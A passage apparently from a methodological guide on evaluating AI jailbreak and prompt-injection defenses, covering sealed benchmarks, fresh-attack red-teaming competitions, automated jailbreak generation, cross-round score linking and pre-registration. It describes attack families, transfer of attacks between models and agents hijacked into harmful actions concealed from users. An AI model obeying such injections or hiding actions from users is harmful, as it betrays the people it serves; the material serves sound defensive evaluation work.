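Thresholdout, the procedure that Dwork and colleagues built for holdout reuse, does depend on such agreement. It has a training set, a holdout set, a tolerance and a budget. For each query, it does the following:

1. If the budget has run out, refuse to answer.
2. Compute the score on both sets.
3. Compare the gap between them with the tolerance, after adding some random noise to the tolerance.
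4. If the gap is smaller, return the training score. The budget stays the same.
5. If the gap is larger, return the holdout score with random noise added, take one unit off the budget and draw new noise for the tolerance.

(The paper's introduction says that the noisy answer comes from the training set, but the algorithm and the proof use the holdout.)

With a tolerance of 4 points, a developer whose filter blocks 80% of the training attacks and 79% of the holdout attacks would usually get the answer 80%, and would learn only that the two scores are close. If another filter blocks 90% of the training attacks and 78% of the holdout attacks, she would get an answer near 78% and lose one unit of budget.

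Dwork and colleagues tested this in the simulation where a careful analyst had reached more than 63% accuracy on random labels. With Thresholdout between her and the holdout set, she no longer overfitted to it. In a second simulation, where 20 of the 10,000 attributes carried some information, she still found a good classifier.

Thresholdout saves budget when the training and holdout sets come from the same population. A model that hasn't overfitted then scores about the same on each, so most queries use none of the budget. Withheld threats, however, are meant to differ from the training threats. A filter that blocks 95% of familiar attacks might block only 40% of an unfamiliar family, a gap of 55 points, without any overfitting. Nearly every query would then use up budget, and Thresholdout would do little more than cap the number of queries and add slight noise to the scores. Nakkiran and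 Błasiok make a similar point about exploratory science, where many hypotheses fit the exploration data but fail on the holdout.

The mismatch doesn't break the guarantee, which Dwork and colleagues prove for any training set, provided that the holdout items are drawn independently from the population of interest and the budget hasn't run out. But with a suite of eight attack families, the guarantee would at best cover other attacks from those same families.

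A custodian could replace the training score with a score on development threats, which are also unfamiliar to the defense. If older defenses had scored 15 points lower on the sealed threats, the custodian could subtract 15 from the development score before comparing. This assumes that the same difference holds for every defense that hasn't overfitted, regardless of its strength or design. Assigning families to the two groups at random would help, but chance differences would remain. If each group had eight families and each defense's results varied independently by 10 points from family to family, the gap would exceed a 4-point tolerance for about 42% of the defenses that hadn't overfitted, even with the right correction. If the results varied by only 3 points, it would do so for less than 1%. The custodian would need to know how much results vary before relying on the comparison, and eight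 families are too few to find out.

For a small suite of deliberately unfamiliar attacks, a strict cap with pass-or-fail answers is simpler and asks for fewer assumptions.

### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't rerun a sealed test, but Truong and colleagues argue that a custodian can keep the content private and still publish the design: what the test measures, how its makers chose the items, and what evidence supports the scores. NIST has long tested face-recognition software this way, using images that vendors never see and publishing its protocols and detailed reports. Auditors can then repeat the test on behalf of outsiders.

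This is a good reply when the audits are thorough. For the jailbreak benchmark, a member organization has reviewed the attack implementations, which is a weaker check than an outside group rerunning the whole test and publishing the results.

Errors are also harder to find in a sealed suite. Anyone could add up the prompts in Young's guardrail study and notice the miscount, because the dataset table was public. In the jailbreak benchmark, one attack wrote its prompts with a Qwen model that MLCommons was also testing. Maple and colleagues noticed the overlap after running the test, disclosed it and worked out that it couldn't change the model's grade. No outsider could have noticed it, because the list of attacks is secret.

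Another oddity is visible from outside but impossible to resolve there. MLCommons measured its judge against replies that people had labeled. The judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe replies and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If it made errors at those rates in the benchmark, and the true share of unsafe replies were *p*, it would report

$$0.836\,p+0.379\,(1-p),$$

which is never below 37.9%. The reported share under attack was 18.65%. Either the judge raised far fewer false alarms in the benchmark than on the labeled replies, or one of the figures is wrong. The labeled replies may simply have been harder to judge. An auditor with both sets could check quickly.

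Evaluators should publish enough for readers to catch such problems. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends reporting the methods, the exact system tested, the uncertainty and the likely sources of error. The oddity is visible only because MLCommons published its judge's error rates. Auditors should also be free to publish the mistakes they find without the custodian's approval.

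The third drawback is unequal access. Truong and colleagues report that Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote them, let Meta test 27 versions of Llama 4, and that Meta published only the strongest. On the eight-threat suite from the earlier example, the best of 27 equally good defenses would score about 7 points too high, an advantage that a rival with one submission would not have.

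Custodians can have conflicts of interest too. Scale AI runs private leaderboards and also sells training data to model developers. People from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA helped create the jailbreak benchmark, and two of the eight systems come from Google. Nothing suggests that anyone misused these positions, but an outsider can't verify that no one did.

Giving every organization the same number of queries and logging them publicly would deal with the Llama problem. MLCommons goes further by choosing the systems itself. To avoid conflicts of interest, the people who can see the attacks also shouldn't work for a company whose system is under test. This is easier for NIST, a government body with no product to sell. An industry consortium depends on its members for much of its expertise, and would probably have to give up some of it to be as independent.

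Some researchers would rather publish everything and counter contamination by continually adding new test items. Truong and colleagues acknowledge the appeal of open tests, which let small groups take part and let anyone check the results. Publishing jailbreaks, though, also gives working attacks to people who want to use them, and MLCommons can't recall a prompt once it is out.

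## Testing with fresh attacks

Whoever holds a sealed suite has to keep it secret for years. A tester can avoid this by using attacks created after the defense is finished, because nobody could have trained the defense on them or tuned a threshold to them.

A fresh attack is one created or collected after the designers freeze the defense. The attackers should also be independent of the designers, because a designer who attacks her own filter will probably try the attacks she had in mind while building it, and the filter is likely to handle those. Independent attackers may query the defense and read about how it works, but they have no part in building it and gain nothing if it does well.

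An attack's freshness guarantees only that nobody used a score on that attack to design the defense. The attack may still closely resemble known ones. For example, any filter with a decoder would stop a newly written base64 prompt. The tester therefore still has to check whether each attack belongs to a new family or is a variant of an old one.

### Running the test

1. **Freeze the defense.** Record the exact model, instructions, filters and thresholds, and change nothing until the test is over. If a company hosts the model, ask it to keep that version available.
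2. **Set the attackers' budget.** Decide how many people will take part, how long they have, how many attempts they get, and what they may know about the defense. Define what counts as a success.
3. **Split the tasks at random.** The attackers develop their attacks on one group of tasks and never see the other.
4. **Choose the final attacks** by their results on the development tasks.
5. **Run them on the withheld tasks.** Run some existing attacks on the same tasks for comparison, and test a few older defenses too.
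6. **Report the results** for each attack family and each kind of task, along with the budget.
7. **Retire or reseal the attacks.** Either give them to designers as training material or lock them away for later tests.

The split in step 3 guards against overfitting by the attackers, a different kind from the one in earlier sections. An attack they have tuned on ten emails may depend on some quirk of those emails, and its success rate on them would then make the defense look weaker than it is.

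The same attack can't be used for both training and held-out testing in step 7, because training on it contaminates later tests. Sealing it adds it to a held-out suite, which brings back the problem of reuse. The tester can also divide the attacks between the two uses, preferably keeping each family together.

### From 11% to 81%

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published a test of this kind in January 2025. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* covers agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. The agents ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024.

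The tests used AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich with four simulated environments: Workspace, Travel, Slack and Banking. In each scenario, the agent encounters an indirect prompt injection while working for a user, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

CAISI staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed new attacks on a random subset of the Workspace tasks, then tested them on the held-out tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 81% for the strongest new one. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so they didn't depend on details of Workspace.

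CAISI doesn't say how many hours or attempts the red team needed, so it's hard to judge how easily someone else could reach 81%. It also doesn't say whether the team used the development tasks or the withheld ones to identify its strongest attack. If the team used the withheld tasks, luck would have raised the score somewhat, but picking the best of a few attacks is very unlikely to account for a 70-point difference.

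The researchers also tried each attack 25 times on CAISI's five hijacking tasks. The average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% for at least one success in 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the second figure would be close to 100%. The agent must therefore have been easy to hijack in some cases and very hard in others. The average hides this variation, which is one reason to report each task separately. Another is that the tasks differ in severity, from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program.

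### Freshness and tailoring

The new attacks differed from the old ones in at least two ways. They were fresh, and the red team had tailored them to this model. Comparing 11% with 81% can't separate the two effects.

Separating them would take one more set of attacks, which the same team would develop with the same budget against a different model. In this table, the 30% is invented and the other two figures are CAISI's:

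| Attacks | Fresh? | Tailored to this model? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing attacks | No | No | 11% |
| New attacks developed on another model | Yes | No | 30% |
| New attacks developed on this model | Yes | Yes | 81% |

With these numbers, using fresh attacks would add 19 points and tailoring them would add another 51. The team could also tune an old attack method to the frozen model. If that worked 75% of the time, the model would be vulnerable mainly to attacks adapted to it, whether or not the method was new.

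The middle row is the most useful for judging whether reuse had inflated an old score, because tailored attacks can break even a defense that nobody tuned to a suite, as they may have done in the study by Nasr and colleagues. For deployment, the relevant row depends on the attacker. Someone who can query the system for weeks will tailor the attack, but someone who plants instructions on a web page for any agent that visits may not know which model will read them.

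An easier check would be to run the new attacks on the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The upgraded version was much more robust to the old attacks. If both versions did equally badly on the new ones, its advantage would be limited to known attacks. CAISI does not report this comparison.

### A competition with 464 attackers

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, later ran a far larger test of indirect prompt injection. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes this test, a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it from the user.

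Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts, and at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes continued at a roughly constant rate until the end, so a longer competition would probably have found more.

The 0.5% is calculated over every attempt, including early drafts and bad ideas, and participants made nearly 600 attempts each on average. It is therefore not the chance that a determined attacker gets through. The rate for the same model might be higher in a competition with fewer beginners.

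The number of successes also overstates the variety of attacks the participants found. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, so those successes should count as roughly one attack family.

After the competition, the organizers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, though there were only 44 such attacks. Attacks that had beaten weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports the same asymmetry. An attack developed on one model can therefore be a serious test of another, particularly if the first model is hard to beat.

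The attackers were independent of the companies whose models they attacked, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped design the competition, together with CAISI and UK AISI. The competition therefore has the same potential conflict of interest as MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark.

### Who receives the attacks

Dziemian explains how Gray Swan divides the data:

| Recipient | What it receives |
|---|---|
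| CAISI and UK AISI | The full dataset, so that they can run the whole benchmark themselves |
| Model developers | Attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, for training defenses |
| Everyone | The scenarios, the judging system and a small sample of attacks |

The public sample includes 95 attacks that worked on Qwen3-VL-235B, an open-weight model, but failed on every closed model. Gray Swan holds back the attacks outside this sample for later evaluations.

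This arrangement lets each developer fix the weaknesses that participants found in its models. The developer still does not have the attacks on its rivals' closed models, so those attacks can provide a partly independent test.

The test is only partly independent because Gray Swan divides the attacks by the model they beat, not by family. If the same template beat models from several companies, each company receives its own copies. A developer can train on them and then do well on the copies Gray Swan held back. Holding back whole families would make the later test stricter, but it would leave developers unable to fix some known weaknesses. Gray Swan could reduce this problem by holding back only a few families for a limited time.

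### Later rounds

Dziemian says Gray Swan plans quarterly competitions with new scenarios and the latest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated June 30, describes a benchmark from the first quarter of 2026. Red-teamers attacked several models in 28 new scenarios, and the benchmark contains 1,130 of their attacks that worked well across models. It replaces an older Gray Swan benchmark on which Claude models had scored nearly perfectly, which left little room to tell them apart.

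In July, Anthropic used the same 1,130 attacks in its card for Claude Opus 5. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded this often:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

These attacks weren't fresh for Opus 5, because red-teamers had written them months before its release. If developers received attacks from this round on the same terms as before, Anthropic could have trained Opus 5 on some of them. The score may still be fair, but by July the benchmark was a held-out suite with the usual weaknesses. Anthropic warns in the same card that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

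Gray Swan tested Sonnet 5 against fresh attacks in a one-week bug bounty. Experts competed for prizes by attacking it and other models in 11 new scenarios, without knowing which model was which. The attack success rate was 0.19% against both Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, 1.41% against the older Sonnet 4.6, 3.08% against GPT-5.5 and 6.66% against Gemini 3.5 Flash. A bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up when that model's card came out.

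The bounty also helps to interpret a test that favored the newer model. Anthropic ran Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, in 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 12.71% of its attempts against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.31% against Sonnet 5, both with extended thinking. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Shade had trained on a set of earlier models that included Sonnet 4.6. In the bounty, where people attacked both models directly, the success rate on coding tasks was 3.3% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.1% for Sonnet 5. That drop is also very large, so Shade's training on Sonnet 4.6 probably explains only a small part of the difference in the Shade test.

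### Generating new prompts automatically

Competitions take time and money, so some researchers generate new test prompts by machine. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, present a system called JBDistill that works as follows:

1. Start with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark.
2. Rewrite them with existing jailbreak methods, using four small open models as practice targets. Four of the methods write single prompts, and another four write conversations.
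3. Test every rewritten prompt on all four practice models.
4. Keep 500 prompts, favoring those that beat the most practice models.

The single prompts from JBDistill succeeded 81.8% of the time, on average, against ten models that were not used to build the suite. Prompts chosen at random from the same pool succeeded 53.1% of the time. The 81.8% therefore measures how well the strongest prompts transfer to other models, and is a poor estimate of how often a typical jailbreak works.

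Strong prompts can be worse than random ones for comparing models. Zhang and colleagues counted the pairs of models whose 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. The share was 86.7% with randomly chosen prompts and 71.1% with the strongest ones, because most models failed on most of the strong prompts. Picking the best prompts for each request in turn came close to providing both strong prompts and good separation of models, with a 73.3% success rate and 84.4% of pairs separated.

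When the researchers built a new suite without any of the old prompts, the ten models ranked in nearly the same order as on the old suite. The rank correlation was 0.822, so only 4 of the 45 pairs of models changed order. This result is useful for replacing a suite whose prompts have leaked.

But the new prompts are variants of old attacks, made from the same requests and the same published methods. A developer who had prepared for those methods could do well on every new version of the suite. The stable ranking also doesn't show that replacing the prompts removes contamination, because the ten models came out before the suite existed and nobody could have tuned them to it. Testing that would require tuning a defense to the first suite and then comparing its scores on both suites.

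JBDistill can cover a new attack family if somebody invents a method and adds it. Zhang and colleagues found that adding methods made the suite more effective, but they say that JBDistill doesn't replace red-teaming. A leave-one-threat-out rotation over the existing methods would show how much those methods have in common.

### Linking one round to the next

The main drawback of fresh attacks is that scores from different rounds aren't comparable. In the competition, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded against the same model 4.7% of the time, and attackers with 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. The competition's rate was lower because it counted everybody's failed attempts, while the benchmark used attacks already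 known to be strong, not because the model had become safer.

Running some older defenses again in each new round provides a link. Suppose three old defenses, A, B and C, take part in two rounds, and a new defense, D, takes part only in the second (all the numbers are invented):

| Defense | Attack success, round 1 | Attack success, round 2 | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 9.5% | × 2.0 |
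| B | 10% | 23.1% | × 2.7 |
| C | 20% | 27.3% | × 1.5 |
| D | – | 12% | – |

The old defenses haven't changed since round 1, so the rise in their scores must come from the attacks. Comparing D's 12% with the round 1 scores would make D look worse than both A and B, but within round 2, D is clearly better than B and a little worse than A. The comparison within round 2 is often all a tester needs.

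To draw a trend over several rounds, the tester has to convert D's score to the scale of round 1. Odds are convenient for this because the converted score can't go below 0% or above 100%. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are a defense's attack success rates in the two rounds, the model is

$$\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}=m\times\frac{p_1}{1-p_1},$$

where *m* measures how much harder round 2 is. The geometric mean of the three changes gives an *m* of about 2.0. D's odds in round 2 are 0.12/0.88, or 0.136. Dividing by 2.0 gives 0.068, which corresponds to a success rate of about 6.4% in round 1.

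That figure is very uncertain. Using only B as the link would give 4.8%, and only C, 8.3%. If the changes in odds follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 95% range for D runs from about 1.6% to 23%. With ten old defenses and the same spread, the range would be about 3.3% to 12%. Linking many rounds in a chain adds a new error at each step, so it helps to keep a few of the same defenses in every round.

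Real results can be less regular than this example. On the benchmark from early 2026, attackers with 15 attempts were about four times as likely to beat GPT-5.5 as Opus 4.8. In the bounty, the success rate against GPT-5.5 was 16 times the rate against Opus 4.8. These ratios differ partly because the benchmark measures success within 15 attempts, while the bounty counts each attempt separately. The tester should use the same measure in both rounds before calculating a link.

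Evaluators should test the old defenses on the new attacks. Defense A was finished before those attacks existed, so its designers couldn't have trained on them. Running the new defense, D, on the old attacks isn't a safe substitute, because its designers may have trained on the attacks from round 1.

Even so, the link can favor new defenses. Attackers have had longer to study the old ones, and may have developed the new attacks on them. Anthropic notes that red-teamers created the early-2026 benchmark by attacking a group of models that included Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the scores of those models aren't directly comparable with the scores of models outside the group. In each round, the defenses in a link should therefore either all be targets while people develop the attacks or all be tested only on the finished attacks.

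The old defenses also have to stay the same. A company can update or withdraw a hosted model, and its filters can change even if the model doesn't. In its card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that its prompt-injection tests reflect a product in which a classifier can pass a request to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the scores are for the combination rather than for Fable 5.1 alone. Open-weight models are safer for linking one quarter's results to the next because a tester can store the weights and run the same copy each time.

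## Fixing the evaluation plan in advance

Even with fresh attacks, a tester who has seen the results can still decide which attacks count as successes, which families to average, which older defense to compare against, and whether a disappointing run had a bug. Each decision may be reasonable, yet together they can favor her defense. Pre-registration means making these decisions in writing before seeing the results.

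### Pre-registration and registered reports

A researcher pre-registers a study by posting her hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a public, date-stamped site before she starts the experiments. She then follows the plan as closely as she can and reports any departures. She can still explore the data, but readers can tell her predictions from patterns she noticed afterwards. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) points out that people use "preregistration" both for plans that reviewers have checked and for plans that nobody has checked.

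With a registered report, a journal always has reviewers assess the plan and, if it is good enough, promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided that the researchers follow the plan. According to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals have adopted it. In the earlier example, twenty teams each test one filter and only the best score gets published. If a journal accepted all twenty plans as registered reports, it would publish all twenty scores.

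*Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023) recommends results-blind review, a lighter version in which researchers finish the study but reviewers first judge the paper without its results. This also reduces the advantage of good scores, but it can't stop researchers from changing the analysis after seeing the data.

### Evidence from medicine and psychology

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered in advance, and 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 later trials were registered in advance, and only 2 (8%) showed a benefit.

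Twelve of those 25 trials found a significant benefit on another cardiovascular measure. If the researchers could have picked their main outcome afterwards, about half might have reported a success. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop, because other things also changed around 2000. For example, ordinary care for heart patients improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit.

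*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared standard psychology papers with registered reports. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the 152 standard papers but only 44% of the 71 registered reports.

Pre-registration without a promise to publish has a weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 pre-registered psychology studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 similar studies that weren't pre-registered. The average share of positive results was 69% in the pre-registered studies and 68% in the others. The pre-registered studies did have a larger median sample size, at 216 compared with 116.

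Together, the psychology results suggest that the promise to publish matters more than the posted plan. The comparison is rough because Scheel and colleagues counted one hypothesis per paper while van den Akker and colleagues counted many, and because the researchers they studied chose whether to register.

### Pre-registered tests of AI defenses

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted workshops on pre-registration in 2020 and 2021, both cited in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023). In *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer argued for registered reports in natural language processing. By 2026, several researchers had pre-registered tests of AI defenses, though apparently not as registered reports.

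Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, came close to a pre-registered leave-one-threat-out test. Kanwat trained a guardrail model on some attack families, withheld others as a group, and predicted that at most 10% of the withheld attacks would get past the full defense. Only 0.9% did, compared with 75% for the original guardrail model.

Kanwat lists 23 registered items in an appendix and marks 11 as confirmed, 4 as refuted, and most of the others as partly supported, inconclusive or untested. One untested prediction was that a gradient-based attack would beat the full defense at most 30% of the time. Kanwat ran that attack only on a simpler version of the defense, where it succeeded on all 20 items. Without the list, readers wouldn't know that a planned test was missing.

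Kanwat also redesigned part of the evaluation after a first round of results, and discloses doing so "with test results in view". The 0.9% comes from the redesigned test, which withheld wording used inside the attacks as well as the attack families. That made the test stricter, so the change probably didn't inflate the defense's result. The defense met its registered target, but the redesign also added a search that adjusts each attack according to the guard's score, and this search beat the full defense on 34 of 50 items.

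*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) is a pre-registered study of whether seven jailbreak defenses fail on the same harmful requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed disclose that they added one pair of defenses after a planned pair proved impossible to measure. They also kept a pair that turned out to be uninformative, because dropping it after seeing the result would have been worse.

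Their results show why a plan should fix the number of runs. On their second chatbot, two runs of the attack seemed to confirm the finding from the first, but a third run showed that the measurement was too unstable to support any conclusion. A team free to stop after two runs could have published the false confirmation.

Some researchers enforce their plans with software. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the command that starts an experiment won't run if the plan differs from the committed version by even one byte. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of models that learn about fluids, used code that kept several test sets locked until the researchers had committed the plan. They opened each set once and didn't reuse it.

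Departures from the plan are common even in careful studies. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) and *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), which both test attacks on AI agents, each report five departures. *TARE* (2026), a study of defenses against hidden backdoors in models, lists six decisions made after the data existed.

### A filled-in plan

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises researchers to start with a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, no experiment could contradict the claim that a defense works. Here is a plan for an invented study that compares two prompt filters:

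| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does filter B, which trains on reworded attacks, stop more unfamiliar jailbreaks than filter A? |
| Attacker | Wants a harmful request to pass, knows how the filter works, can send up to 2,000 words, and can't see the filter's scores |
| Families | Role-play, academic pretexts, encoding, odd-character strings, hidden instructions, translation, emotional appeals, split requests |
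| Boundaries | Each attack belongs to the family of its main mechanism. Each fold also removes from training any other attack that uses the withheld mechanism |
| Attack budget | 500 harmful requests per family, with 20 prewritten attacks for each. A filter stops a request only if it blocks all 20 |
| Selection rule | 20 settings per filter. A script sets each threshold at 1% false alarms, then keeps the setting that does best on validation attacks from the seven training families |
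| Main score | Share of requests that B stops minus the share that A stops, averaged over eight folds |
| Other results | Every fold, the worst fold, and false alarms on separate harmless data |
| Smallest gain that counts | 5 points. The team will claim a useful gain if the whole 95% interval is above 5, and rule one out if the whole interval is below 5. Anything else is inconclusive |
| Queries | One per filter in each fold, 16 in total. The team may repeat a crashed run only if it produced no score |
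| Earlier exposure | The team has read about all eight families and tested eleven early versions of B on role-play and encoding. It doesn't know what was in the base model's pretraining data. It will repeat the analysis without those two families |
| Departures | The team will keep a dated public log, report the planned analysis beside any changed one, and label later additions as exploratory |
| Publication | The team will post all results by June 30, whatever they are |

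The selection rule is pooled validation, so the withheld family plays no part in choosing the settings.

The attack budget follows another recommendation from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which is to combine attacks separately for each input. Suppose one attack beats a filter on 20 of 100 requests, and a second attack beats it on a different 20. The filter's robust accuracy is 80% against either attack alone, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 40 requests, so the relevant figure is 60%. In general,

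$$\frac1n\sum_x\min_a r_a(x)\;\le\;\min_a\frac1n\sum_x r_a(x),$$

where $r_a(x)$ is 1 if the filter stops attack *a* on request *x* and 0 if it doesn't. The left side is the figure to report.

Setting a minimum gain in advance can change the conclusion. Suppose B leads A by 14 points on role-play, 11 on encoding, and 9, 8, 6, 5, 3 and 0 on the other six families. The average lead is 7.0 points, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 10.7. Without a plan, the team could announce a statistically significant improvement. Under this plan, where the minimum gain is 5 points, the result is inconclusive because the interval extends below 5.

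With this much variation between families, B would need an average lead of about 8.7 points to pass. The team should estimate the required lead before registering, since it may find that eight families are too few.

B's two largest leads are on the families the team had already used for testing. Without those families, its average lead falls to 5.2 points, with an interval from 1.7 to 8.6. Earlier exposure may explain the drop, or B may be better at handling role-play and encoding.

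If the team later changes the analysis, it can report both the planned and the changed version, as van den Akker and colleagues did. They decided after registering that their main comparison would be fairer without some of the hypotheses. They reported the comparison with and without those hypotheses, and the conclusion was the same.

### Locking a suite with a hash

The team could also fix the attacks in advance without revealing them. A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short string, its fingerprint. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the fingerprint of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody has published a way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

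A custodian can use this to show that a sealed suite hasn't changed:

1. Put the attacks, the scoring code and a long random number in one file.
2. Compute the file's hash and post it on a public site that records the date.
3. After the test, give the file to an auditor or publish it.
4. The auditor computes the hash again. If it matches the posted one, the file is the same.

In symbols, the custodian publishes

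$$c=\text{SHA-256}(r\,\|\,\text{suite}),$$

where *r* is the random number and the bars mean joining the two together. Without *r*, someone who suspected that the suite was a particular set of public prompts could hash those prompts and check for a match. The custodian can also hash each family separately, with its own random number, and later reveal one family while keeping the others sealed.

A hash doesn't prove when someone created a file. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) publishes the hash of a plan and the time the researchers froze it, but acknowledges that only their private repository records that time. Readers can check that a copy of the plan matches the hash, but have to trust the date. Submitting the hash to an independent site that records when it arrived would solve this.

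A hash also can't show that the suite stayed secret or that the custodian used it in the test. A dishonest custodian could post hashes for ten suites and later reveal only the one with the most convenient result. The plan should therefore name a single hash for each test, and an auditor should rerun at least part of the test from the revealed file.

### Attacks that nobody can script

The strongest objection to pre-registration is that good attackers respond to what they find. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied thirteen published defenses for classifiers. Most of the designers had already tried adaptive attacks, which are built for a particular defense. Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen, reducing accuracy far below the reported figures. No single strategy would have worked on every defense, and they concluded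 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

Kanwat's results support the objection. A search through a fixed list of attack forms beat the full defense on only 4 of 50 items, well within the registered target, but the search that responded to the guard's score beat the defense on 34. A plan that lists every attack in advance can therefore guarantee a weak test.

But a team can register the process instead of the attacks. The invented study could add this entry:

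> Two people who built neither filter will each spend 40 hours attacking each filter, with full access to its code and weights. They may try anything within the threat model. They will develop attacks on 100 requests, choose a final attack for each filter when time runs out, and run it on 400 other requests. They will log every attack they try.

This gives the attackers the same freedom as in a fresh-attack test, but the team can't respond to the scores by adding hours to one filter's test or stopping the other's early. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends that researchers report each attack's settings and how they chose them, so that readers can judge how thoroughly the attackers adapted to the defense. It also recommends a short table of varied, well-tuned attacks over a long table of similar ones.

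A team can also add a stopping rule when something unexpected happens. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, one part of the experiment kept failing. Before the fifth attempt, the researchers wrote down that they would record the result as missing if it failed again. The fifth attempt also failed, and they followed the rule.

The tester should also say in advance which defenses she will attack. If she attacked thirty and reported only the thirteen she broke, readers would think every defense fails. Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that major conferences had accepted and that each illustrated a different idea. They later found that some failed in similar ways, but still reported every defense they had first chosen. They also described their work in the order it happened, starting with their first guesses about each defense's weaknesses. Readers have to trust that no defense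 was left out, because Tramèr and colleagues said so only when they published their results. If they had posted the list beforehand, anyone could have checked it.

Registering the process doesn't guarantee a strong attack. If two people fail after 40 hours, a better team might succeed in ten. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* similarly warns that a completely ineffective defense could satisfy every item on its own checklist.

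### Exposure and unrepresentative families

A plan can't undo what the team has already learned from a public suite. If the team discloses its earlier tests, readers will know that the score may be too high, but not by how much.

A plan also cannot make the withheld families representative of future threats. In 29 of the 34 cases where Kanwat's later search beat the full defense, the attack used an arrangement that appeared in none of the withheld attacks used to measure the 0.9%. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar problem with their strongest defense, a model that screens prompts and replies. Attacks from their main search method succeeded against it 3% of the time, compared with 19% for a second method that used about a thirtieth of the search effort. If they had registered only the first method and followed that plan exactly, they would have reported 3%.
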